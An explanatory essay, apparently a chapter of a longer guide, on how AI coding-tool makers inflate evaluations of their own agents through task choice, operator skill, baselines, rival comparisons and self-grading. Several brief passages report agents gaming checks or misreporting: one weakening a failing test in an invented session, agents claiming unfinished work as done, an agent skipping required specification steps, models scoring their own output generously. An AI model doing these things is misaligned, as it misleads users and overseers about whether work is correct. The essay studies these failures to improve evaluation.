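| Experiment | Models | Tasks | Success with the full request | Success with the changed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 7 | 381 | 34–54% | 30–46%, an average drop of 6.4 points |
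| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | 1 (Seed OSS 36B) | 700 variants | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 5 | 75 | 21–51% | 15–27% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming half | 4 | 150 | 67–85% | 1–9% |

The sharp drop in the last row is partly due to how Trinh and colleagues selected their tasks. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the missing details, so an agent that didn't ask for them would almost always fail. Their result is good evidence that agents ask too little, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary vagueness hurts performance. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user caused some of the failures. About 12% of the failure labels they assigned were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned.

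Kim and colleagues' estimate of 6.4 points is the best of these for everyday requests. All seven models did worse, by 4.0 to 8.0 points. But the experiment left out the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It also gave the agent a single request with no chance to clarify, whereas real users can reply when an agent goes wrong.

When Kim and colleagues rewrote formal issues casually but kept all the information, none of the eight comparisons showed a significant change. Success on bug fixes depended mainly on whether the request stated the desired behaviour. Removing that lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, whereas removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and the miscellaneous information lowered them by 1.8 points in total. In *Asking What Matters*, error messages were more strongly associated with success than expected behaviour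 was, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the two experiments may not disagree.

Makers probably supply details such as error handling and test examples without thinking about it, because they know what their software should do. Most users leave these details out. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025) reports on 48 requests that eight students and eight professional developers wrote to AI coding tools. All but one request listed functions the program should have, but only nine specified how it should handle errors, and only three included examples that could serve as tests. The participants rated the resulting code 2.8 out of 5 on average. Those ratings are out of date because the tools are old (one ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo), but people's habits in writing requests may have changed less.

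Telling an agent to ask questions can recover some of the success lost when a task is worded too briefly. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 issues and tested six models on them. When the instructions required the agent to question a simulated user who knew the full issue, success rose by as much as 74% relative to working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues. Without such an instruction, the models almost never asked. A maker who routinely tells the agent to ask questions should therefore report that instruction as part of the protocol.

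Wording can also change how tools rank. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, MiMo V2.5 Pro came fourth of seven models on the original issues but second on the realistic requests, ahead of a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task.

### The best of five wordings

Even wordings that make no difference to a tool can produce an inflated score, if its makers try several and report the best.

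Suppose a tool succeeds on half of all tasks. Its makers write five equally good versions of its instructions, try each on a different set of ten tasks, and publish the highest score. Each version has a 17% chance of scoring 7 or more out of 10, but the published score has a 61% chance of being that high.

If *X* is the number of successes for one version, the average of the highest score is:

E[best of five] = Σ (1 − P(*X* ≤ *k*)⁵), summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, 9, ≈ 6.8

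The makers can therefore expect to report about 6.8 out of 10 for a tool whose true rate is 5 out of 10. They have recorded every result correctly, and they may believe they have found the best wording. With twenty versions instead of five, they could expect to report 7.9.

Testing the winning version on fresh tasks removes the excess. If the makers run it on ten tasks that played no part in choosing it, its expected score is 5, because the luck that made it win does not carry over. If the version really was better than the others, that part of its advantage would carry over. The makers don't need to know in advance how much of the lead was luck, but they have to publish the second score even if it is disappointing.

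Larger tests also shrink the excess, though more slowly. With 100 tasks for each of the five versions, the best would score about 56% on average instead of 68%. The excess is also smaller if all five versions are tested on the same tasks and tend to succeed and fail together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) makes this point about AI companies that test several versions of a model in private. Outsiders don't know how many versions were tested or how closely their results agree, so they cannot apply a fixed correction.

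That paper also recounts that, before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform where models compete head to head, and released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice for Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on such contests, and found that choosing the best of 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that even without private testing, when every model takes the test only once, the top-ranked model has probably had some good luck.

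Running the same agent again gives its makers another chance to pick a lucky result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck, so a reader should ask for the average of several runs.

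### When makers' own tasks are the better test

Makers can fairly reply that their tasks are real work and that a public benchmark may be less realistic. Slinko and colleagues, who work at the programming-tools company JetBrains, examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in the company's products. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in one version of SWE-bench, but they made up less than half of the messages in real sessions with at least three messages. The engineers also asked the agent to explain code, plan changes, review work and run commands, and often moved from one kind of request to another.

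But Slinko and colleagues also analysed three public collections of sessions with coding agents, which differed from JetBrains' sessions and from one another. They conclude that no benchmark is realistic for everyone and that benchmark builders should state the intended use. Makers' own work isn't representative of everyone's either. A team that builds a coding agent works mostly on one large program that its members know well, which is real work but may have little in common with maintaining a hospital's billing system.

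A self-hosted evaluation is stronger evidence when the claim is about the same kind of work as the tasks and the makers did not pick those tasks to suit the tool. If a team gave its agent every bug report that arrived in March, worded as the reporters wrote them, the success rate could predict the agent's results for April better than any public benchmark. The success rate would be weaker evidence if the team had chosen 20 of those reports and rewritten them.

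Outsiders also need a way to check how tasks were chosen. According to Kim and colleagues, outsiders cannot use or inspect CursorBench, a benchmark that the company Cursor built from real coding sessions. Companies often have good reasons to keep customers' code private, but they could still publish the rule for choosing tasks, how many tasks they rejected and the range of task types, or let an outsider draw the sample under a confidentiality agreement.

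## Checking who ran the tool and what they knew

Even when the tasks are fair, a tool's makers may get better results than a newcomer because they know undocumented steps and notice early when a run is going wrong. Published results seldom show this advantage.

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), the researchers prepared an agent, but four experienced engineers at AKE Technologies used it. The researchers had already found that a language model could carry out key steps in programming industrial robots. The company's head of robot programming took the tasks from real projects. On two days eight weeks apart, the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The agent did worst on the three kinds of task closest to the researchers' earlier tests.

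Fares and Herbold prepared three "skills" (ready-made instructions that an agent can load) for the first day and explained them to the engineers. Only one engineer used a skill, and only once. The engineers also asked the agent to make every change, even adding a comma. The agent's first answers were often a good starting point, but it kept regenerating large parts of the code, and in long conversations it drifted away from partly correct solutions.

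The researchers did not do the same tasks themselves, so the study doesn't measure a developer effect. The agent was also handicapped because it couldn't see the robot simulation and, to keep customers' code confidential, ran on an open-weight model on the company's own server. A better model would probably have finished more tasks, but Fares and Herbold would still have misjudged how people would use the agent.

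### One task, two operators

In the following invented example, one of an agent's developers and a newcomer each use the agent to fix a bug that makes some invoices a cent too high. Both start from the same bug report. The newcomer's only other guide is the documentation, which says to open the project, describe the problem, review the changes and run the tests.

| Step | Maker | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
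| 1. Start | Opens a fresh session, because leftovers from earlier work confuse the agent | Continues yesterday's session |
| 2. Request | Pastes the bug report and names the file that does the rounding | Pastes the bug report |
| 3. First plan | Sees that the agent wants to change the database, stops it after three minutes and restarts | Lets it run |
| 4. Failing test | Knows that this test always fails on this computer and tells the agent to ignore it | Asks the agent to fix it, and the agent weakens the test |
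| 5. Small slip | Corrects one line by hand | Asks the agent, which rewrites the whole file |
| 6. Final check | Opens a discounted invoice, where rounding has gone wrong before | Sees that the tests pass and accepts the change |

The maker has a correct fix after 25 minutes. The newcomer spends more than an hour, and discounted invoices are still wrong. If the maker writes that the agent fixed the bug in 25 minutes, the statement is true but leaves out six things the maker did.

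One more sentence in the documentation would cover step 1. Steps 2, 4 and 6 depend on knowing the invoice program, so someone who had maintained that program for years but was new to the agent might do them as well as the maker. Step 3 is the hardest to pass on, because the maker learned it by watching the agent fail. Makers who test a coding agent on their own code know both the agent and the code, and their results don't show which knowledge helped.

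Recognising a bad run is valuable even if it does nothing to make the agent more reliable. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds, *T* is the length of a full run and *d* is the time it takes to notice a failure, then the average time to a success is:

*T* + *d* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Suppose half of all runs fail and a full run takes 20 minutes. A maker who spots a failure after three minutes needs 23 minutes on average to get a successful run, while a newcomer who notices only at the end needs 40. A maker who records only the successful runs will report 20 minutes.

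Maiorano offers an easy way to vary what the user knows. His simulated customers range from beginners to experts, and each gives up after a set number of turns, between two and eight. They could reveal some places where newcomers get stuck, although the maker still has to imagine what a beginner would do.

### Measuring experience

Small studies of coding agents give little evidence that experience has a large effect. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Those who had used it before resolved 3 of 4 issues and the others 13 of 25, but one more failure among the experienced users would have erased the difference. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) found that how often people had used Copilot, an older kind of assistant, had no significant effect. If anything, less frequent users gained slightly more from an agent, perhaps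 because it works more independently.

The operator's knowledge of the project may matter more. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that in a study of 19 Cursor users, the main barrier was the agent's lack of project-specific or unwritten knowledge, and that supplying that knowledge improved success.

Anthropic has far more data, from users of its own products. In an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation with Claude. Within the same narrow task, the difference was about 3 points. The longer-term users may have learned from practice, but early adopters may also have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got nothing out of Claude had probably stopped using it.

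Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users whom a model rated as novices at their task reached "verified success", meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

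These figures fit the idea that skilled operators rescue bad runs, but the measurement is partly circular. The model rated users' expertise by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. A model also rated success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. The expertise rating also covers skill at the task rather than skill with the tool. The robot engineers had 7 to 14 years of experience with their simulation software and still finished few tasks with the agent.

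Experienced users also approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder notes that the increase in interruptions is small. The maker in the invented session behaves the same way, but that doesn't show that the interruptions came at the right moments.

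### An exam-grading system built by its user

In the exam-grading system that Weber and colleagues describe, a language model proposes a score for each answer, and the teacher accepts or changes it. Barbara Weber built the system, used it, and was the expert on the exams it graded, so she knew almost everything an operator could know. The paper calls this combination of roles a "triple union". She has a background in software engineering but wrote none of the code by hand.

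After three working days, the system had 415 automated tests and could grade a real exam with 324 answers from 27 students. By the study's cut-off on 9 July 2026, it had 804 tests and about 9,000 lines of non-test code.

Four features passed every test and then failed in use:

- A document preview showed a security error, because real browsers block the method it used.
- A feature that generated text silently produced nothing, because a length limit cut off the model's response.
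- An operation that overwrote existing data did damage when the model returned an empty response.
- A plot from a computational notebook was too large for the model supplier's interface.

The tests used simple stand-ins for the browser and the language model, so they could not catch these faults. The most serious defect, which was of a different kind, made edits to one exam appear in another. Several hundred tests passed despite this defect, and it was found only when a person noticed it on the screen. A report for students also met its specification and passed its tests, but it contained checkboxes instead of the readable feedback students needed. Moving the system to a server exposed further problems, including a missing software component and a password setting that the server software had garbled.

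Weber and colleagues accept that their speed won't transfer to other projects, since their expert was always available and could judge a new version within minutes. But they consider the same setting a hard test of their main claim, that evaluation has become the bottleneck in software development. If checking held up the work even with an expert so readily available, it should hold up the work more on projects where expert judgement is harder to get.

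That argument works if the effort of checking creates the bottleneck. Weber and colleagues, however, attribute most of their trouble to neglect. Checks were available, but nobody ran them, or they tested the wrong thing. A developer working alone is not a hard test for neglect, and may be an easy one, because no colleague asks her where the tests are and no separate tester can hold back a release. A team with a tester may skip fewer checks, even though each one takes more effort.

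The case also lacks the data needed to show that checking was the bottleneck. Weber and colleagues do not break down the hours spent on checking, specifying, waiting and deploying, and they did not systematically keep transcripts of the building sessions. The defects prove that the checks were inadequate, but not that checking was the slowest part of the work. An automated test in a real browser might have caught the preview fault without extra human judgement.

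In this case, serious faults came to light only when somebody used the system, even with an expert developer, hundreds of passing tests and a carefully designed protocol.

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) reports a similar project whose developer, according to Weber and colleagues, was neither the user nor an expert in the subject. Users there also found a defect that the automated controls had missed. This supports the argument about the need for human judgment, though both projects used assistants from the same model family. The developer co-wrote the paper, which reports that obsessive use of the tool harmed the developer's personal relationships and caused physical strain. Customers who use the tool less intensively may not get the same results.

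### 391 sessions with the same owner

Zhang and Song (2026), in *Written by AI, Managed by AI*, report on 391 consecutive sessions in which Hui Zhang directed AI agents in rebuilding an app for the Chinese platform WeChat. The agents had built a large system of codes for tasks and decisions, and sometimes reported work as finished when the files showed it wasn't. Zhang and Song call this "index sickness". To remedy it, Zhang kept the project's current state in a short file, overwritten after each task, and moved its history into separate logs written in ordinary language.

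Zhang made 45 corrections in 57 recorded sessions before the change (0.79 per session) and 20 in 38 afterwards (0.53 per session). Cases of index sickness fell from nine to none. Zhang owned the project, designed the remedy and judged its success, and an AI system wrote the paper's text under Zhang's direction. Zhang and Song disclose all of this and describe three safeguards against confirmation bias.

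Zhang and Song preserved the session records from session 136 onwards. An outsider could use these records to count the corrections again and look for cases that the paper omits. But the records don't cover the first third of the project, and Zhang and Song have published only part of the project's records.

The evaluation also relied on facts that others can trace, such as the length of the agents' instructions, which fell from 308 lines to about 80. This is better than asking Zhang how satisfying the tool was. But shorter instructions do not guarantee better software, and the number of corrections depends on Zhang, who could have become more tolerant or set easier work.

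The third safeguard is the remedy itself. Each session's log is added to and not overwritten, which should make it harder to change the story later. This works only if someone can check that nobody edited the old entries. It also doesn't limit which episodes the paper selects or how it interprets them. All three safeguards leave in place a bias that a second person could have removed by classifying the corrections without knowing which came before the change.

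The numbers are not decisive. If corrections occur independently and nothing had changed, a fall at least this large would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the disappearance of index sickness, since the old rate would have produced six cases in 38 sessions. However, the later records are much sparser, with 38 from a range of 143 session numbers, compared with 57 from a range of 79 in the earlier period.

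Zhang and Song also consider whether Zhang had become more experienced. They reply that an earlier clean-up, around session 140, had cut the rules by more than half without ending the failures. This is a fair argument against the idea that Zhang steadily improved with practice. But by about session 222 the project had moved from designing the architecture to intensive development, so the kind of work changed at roughly the same time as the remedy.

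### Protocol drift

Protocol drift is the gap that develops during a study between the written procedure and what people and agents do. A tool's makers cause some of this drift when they improve the procedure as they learn. Weber and colleagues added a review step on the fifth day and used three models in turn to write the code. Fares and Herbold replaced unused skills with files that the agent loaded automatically. The share of AI-assisted solutions that followed all of the company's programming rules then rose from 2 of 10 to 5 of 8. The engineers had also had eight weeks to practise, so either the new files or the practice could explain the rise.

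Agents cause drift too. On the fifth day of the exam-grading project, only 5 of 39 code changes had the written specification the protocol required, and eight changes to the user interface had no test. The agent had carried out many steps without stopping, and nobody noticed until afterwards. Weber then blocked the agent from writing directly to the main version of the code. Of the next 27 changes, 26 had a test and 22 had a specification.

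*LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains that written rules are unreliable because a model follows a step in a prompt only with some probability. If a step must happen every time, ordinary software outside the model has to run it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with even a trivial rule tended to fall as an agent wrote more code within a session. Short demonstrations may therefore make a protocol look more dependable than it will be over a long working day.

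Makers can finalize the protocol before the runs they use as evidence, or number each version and report its results separately. In both cases they should count how often each required step took place, because an experiment in which every change had a specification is different from one in which only 5 of 39 changes did.

### What to log

The log should cover every run from the moment the operator opens the tool:

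- **Interventions:** everything the operator typed, approved, refused or changed by hand, with the time and the reason.
- **Restarts:** how long the run had lasted and what made the operator stop it.
- **Prompt edits:** the text before and after, including changes to standing instructions, settings and the model version.
- **Abandoned runs:** the time spent, and whether the operator dropped the task or finished it without the tool.

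For step 3 of the invented session, the entry might read: "Stopped after 3 minutes. The plan included a database change, and those runs have never worked. Restarted with the same request." The reason for stopping is the most useful part of the entry because someone can turn it into an instruction for the next user.

It also helps to note, for each step, whether a newcomer could have learned to take it from the documentation. If newcomers usually couldn't have, either the documentation has gaps or the tool needs a skilled operator. Logs don't include requests that makers never try because they expect them to fail, so before the study begins, makers could list what they normally avoid.

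### Bias or preview

Makers can reply that other people will acquire their skill, so their results are a preview of what trained users will achieve rather than a sign of bias. Researchers in other fields face the same question when a method's inventors get better results than anyone else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. The researchers tracked the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) from 802 developers at a software company. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it was higher among developers who had used it more. The researchers' main estimate of the total gain is 46% at the usage level of April 2026. A trial that covered only people's first days with the tools could have missed most of that gain.

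Time alone did not produce the gain, which on average levelled off after the first month. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output by the ninth month, while light users gained nothing. Developers chose how much to use AI, so productive people may have used it more, and He and colleagues treat the link between accumulated use and output as an association. The robot engineers finished 3 of 12 tasks with the agent on the first day, but only 1 of 9 after eight weeks in which they could use it as they liked.

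Formal training might work better than leaving people to practise. *Agentic Education* (2026) reports that 27 people who took a course on Claude Code rated their own skills higher afterwards on all ten questions, with the largest gains among beginners. This is evidence that they became more confident. The course may also have improved their work, but self-ratings can't show whether it did.

Some of the makers' knowledge is probably easier to teach than the rest. Anyone can learn to open a fresh session, and many people could learn to recognise a bad plan. But few customers will know a tool as well as the person who designed it, and none will have written the makers' code. Makers who call their results a preview are making a prediction, which they could test by training a few outsiders for a stated number of hours and giving them the same tasks. None of these studies did that, so how much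 of the makers' advantage can be taught is still unknown.

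## Checking the comparison and the scoring

A baseline is what a tool is compared with, such as the same work done without it or with a rival tool. A tool's makers usually choose the baseline and often decide what counts as a good result. A badly chosen baseline or measure can make an ordinary tool look impressive, even when the tasks were fair and a newcomer ran the tool.

### When the baseline is a guess

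Some evaluations have no baseline. Barbara Weber built the first version of her exam-grading system in three working days, but nobody built the same system without AI. A reader who finds three days impressive is comparing it with a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. Some makers make this guess themselves, for example by reporting that the tool saved them two weeks.

METR has tested how well programmers make such guesses. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI on it. When they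 could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use any tool or none. The trial estimated:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
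| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The uncertainty range for the measured increase in time is 2% to 39%. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A programmer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would estimate that the task takes about 149 minutes without AI, and would report saving 30 minutes when the task had actually taken 19 minutes longer.

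The programmers also supplied the measured times, by recording how long they spent on each task. These records contradicted their overall impression, so makers have good reason to log hours as they work rather than estimate them at the end.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of their setting had contributed to the slowdown, and they warned that it might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. METR's estimates no longer showed a slowdown in the follow-up that began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment. Some programmers also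 said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, which hours alone don't measure.

The trial's lasting finding is the gap between felt and measured speed, though the gap's present size is unknown. METR knows of no other study that has measured both in the same people, and a trial of 16 programmers using early-2025 tools can't show how much users of today's agents misjudge their effect on speed. But it does show that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, so an estimate of time saved can't replace a baseline.

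A survey METR published in May 2026 suggests that people may be able to correct for this error. The median answer among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand but matters little to the project.

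METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected, or had work that AI helps with less. At the other extreme, seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. AI companies ask for the same kind of judgement when they survey their own staff.

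### Before and after

A before-and-after comparison at least uses real measurements, but other things change between them. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* describes a hypothetical company that adopts AI in January and ships code faster by June. In the same months it also hired twelve engineers, reworked its system for building and testing software, and switched cloud provider. Zhang's count of corrections before and after the remedy for "index sickness" has the same weakness.

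Comparing people who chose the tool with people who didn't avoids the problem of timing, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Third Bit cites a two-year study by Stray and colleagues in which programmers who used Copilot had already been more active than their colleagues before it arrived. The length of the study matters too. Third Bit also cites a study of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, in which development sped up a lot but only temporarily, while the code became more complex and stayed that way. A maker who stopped measuring after a month would have seen mostly the benefit.

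Random assignment deals with most of these problems, and makers can use it on their own staff. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with 96 of Google's engineers on one complex task. They estimated that three of Google's AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide uncertainty range. Because this self-hosted evaluation had a proper baseline, it supports the claim that Google's own engineers do that kind of task faster with the tools than without them. Paradis and colleagues warned that the figure might not apply to other tools or later dates.

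METR's trial found the opposite less than a year later. Both trials assigned AI at random, so their results probably differ because the tools, tasks and people were different. Becker and colleagues at METR describe the Google task as artificial, whereas their tasks came from the programmers' own projects.

They also object to measuring productivity by lines of code or pull requests, because AI can raise those numbers without more work getting done. It may write longer code for the same function, or people may split one change into several pull requests. Having programmers define each task before the coin flip prevents this. He and colleagues' estimate of a 46% gain in pull requests lacks this safeguard.

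### An unfair fight with a rival

Many customers for a new coding agent already use another one, so its makers should usually compare it with a rival as well as with unaided work. Adding a rival gives the makers new ways to bias the result.

A tool's makers can compare it with a weak rival. *How Not to Be a Bioinformatician*, a satirical guide to bad practice, recommends comparing a new algorithm with methods more than a decade old. With AI tools, even last year's version may be outdated enough to make a weak rival. A reader should check which version of the rival was tested and which language model it ran on. If the makers' agent used a newer model, the comparison may show only that the newer model is better.

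Makers can also leave the rival at its default settings after spending months adjusting their own tool. Testing with defaults can be fair, since many customers never change them, but then both tools should use them. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* holds that the people behind a neutral comparison should, as a group, know every method about equally well. Its example is a study of two curve-fitting techniques whose authors included experts in each. A company is unlikely to write a paper with its competitor, but it could ask the competitor to check the settings, or spend equal time setting up each tool and report the hours.

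Unequal debugging is harder to spot because every step in it looks like good practice. Suppose two equally good agents could each solve 36 of 50 tasks, but faults in the test setup, such as a missing software package, make each agent fail six of those tasks, leaving both with 30 successes. The makers are surprised by their own agent's failures, so they investigate and repair the six faults. The rival's failures don't surprise them, so they don't investigate. They publish a result of 72% against 60%, and the entire difference comes from repairing the faults for only one agent.

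Makers have little reason to check whether their own agent passed a test by accident, but they may look closely at a rival that does suspiciously well. In a fair procedure, they investigate the same number of failures and successes for each tool, preferably before anyone has added up the scores. If the paper doesn't say how the makers handled failed runs, readers can check the repository for signs of uneven treatment, such as many fixes to the code that connects the makers' own tool to the test and none to the code for the rival.

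### The self-assessment trap

Publishing rules can lead even careful researchers to make comparisons of this kind. In *The self-assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) describe how journals and referees in computational biology require the inventors of a method to compare it with others, which makes those inventors "judge, jury and executioner". They surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and none presented a method that was good but not the best.

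Norel and colleagues attribute much of this to selective reporting. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures, and when a paper used more than two, most methods failed to come first on all of them. A tool can come first on some measure by chance. If five equally good tools are compared on ten unrelated measures, each has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If three measures are chosen in advance, each tool has a less than 1% chance of coming first on all three. Real measures overlap, so the gap between these probabilities would be smaller in practice.

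*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) found a milder form of the same pattern in 55 papers on methods for sorting data into categories. None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method concluded that it was worse than its competitors, while five of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods named no clear winner. The 43 papers divided fairly evenly between claims that the new method was better overall, that it had similar accuracy with some other advantage, and that it only performed similarly. Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping was subjective.

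Researchers can get such one-sided results without being dishonest. They may abandon a method that loses, or keep improving it until it wins and only then write the paper. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* also blames editors and reviewers who expect a new method to win everywhere. If nearly every maker reports first place, a reader learns very little from that result.

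The rest of the table can still be useful. *The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 post on the blog Simply Statistics, recalls a genome analysis conference where every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Makers want their own tool to win but usually care less about how the others rank, so several competing makers ranking the same tool second is better evidence than any of them ranking their own first.

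### Measures made to fit the tool

Education researchers have studied what happens when the people who design a teaching programme also design the test of its success. They measure effects in standard deviations, which compare a difference with how much pupils' scores usually vary. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that earlier reviews often found effects twice as large on researchers' own tests as on independent ones. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) analysed studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US collection of education research, and still found larger effects on researchers' own tests after accounting for study quality and other characteristics.

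Gilbert and Soland used pupils' answers to individual questions to try to explain the gap between the two kinds of test. Across 54 effects from 32 randomised trials, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th. Effects were larger on tests where the programme helped much more with some questions than with others. Taking this into account reduced the gap to 0.12, leaving about 85% of it unexplained. They also cite a study in which removing one question from a test shrank the programme's effect by 40%.

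Researchers might produce such a test unintentionally, because they know which ideas the lessons stressed and may write questions in the same words. Makers of a coding agent can do the same. If their agent writes thorough documentation, they may come to see documentation as an important part of good code and give it a quarter of the marks.

But an independent test can also be too far from what the programme taught, as Gilbert and Soland point out. A course on fractions could work well and barely change the score on a general mathematics test. A benchmark that checks only whether code runs would miss an improvement in documentation. Part of the gap between the two kinds of test may therefore be benefits that the outside test couldn't detect, so the gap doesn't measure how much the researchers exaggerated. Makers can report a measure of their own alongside one that somebody else designed, and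 say which they would have chosen before seeing the results.

### Testers who want to please

Asking outsiders for their opinion doesn't guarantee an independent score. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, interviewed 450 male university students and motorised rickshaw drivers in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same video on two identical phones and said that one phone used her new video player. Of these men, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The effect was strongest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. In that group, 35 preferred her phone and 7 preferred the other.

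In the second experiment, one phone showed a visibly blurrier and jerkier version of the video. When the interviewer claimed neither phone as their own, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad video and 38 preferred the good one. When the foreign interviewer said the bad one was hers, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one.

Professional programmers are probably more like the students, whose social status was similar to the interviewers'. The students also favoured the interviewer's phone when the videos were identical, by 49 to 25, but only 10 of 50 chose it when its video was worse. The wish to please may therefore matter most when two tools are nearly equal, which is also when makers most need an honest opinion. A maker's colleagues have a further reason to be kind, because they have to keep working with the maker.

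People can favour a tool without knowing who made it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The items in each pair differed only in appearance and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the "new" one. Performance changed less than opinion did, but people still had 9.7% fewer misses with the "new" mouse. Measuring what people do is therefore safer than asking what they like, and it's safer still to call the tools A and B and have someone other than the maker run the session.

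### One model family as author and examiner

AI tools allow a kind of circularity that older software didn't. One copy of a language model can write a program, a second can write the tests, and a third can judge the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus, for instance, helped write the tests for *MuninAI*. The copies may share the same misunderstandings, so they may not provide three independent opinions.

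Suppose an agent's program has ten faults, five careless slips and five caused by misreading the request. If an independent tester writes tests that catch 80% of each kind, two faults remain. If the same model writes the tests, they might catch 80% of the slips but none of the misreadings, because the tests repeat the misreadings. Six faults would then remain in a program that passes every test. These numbers are invented, and how often a model's tests repeat its program's misreadings will vary by task.

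Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured a similar circularity in translation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in several languages. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts then scored the translations. The table gives each translator's average rank across four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish), where lower is better.

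| Translator | Gemini sets and marks the test | GPT sets and marks the test | Claude sets and marks the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked itself first, so the winner was whichever model set and marked the test. Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as the rank it gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 ≈ −0.55, the strongest self-bias of the three.

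The models' self-bias came from both writing the test and marking it. When a separate scoring program marked the translations, the self-bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. An outside judge would therefore have removed most of Claude's advantage but less than a fifth of GPT's, which came mainly from the texts GPT had written. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled one another, even when the topics differed and the model was told to vary them. They think a model translates text in its own style more accurately and scores its own output more generously.

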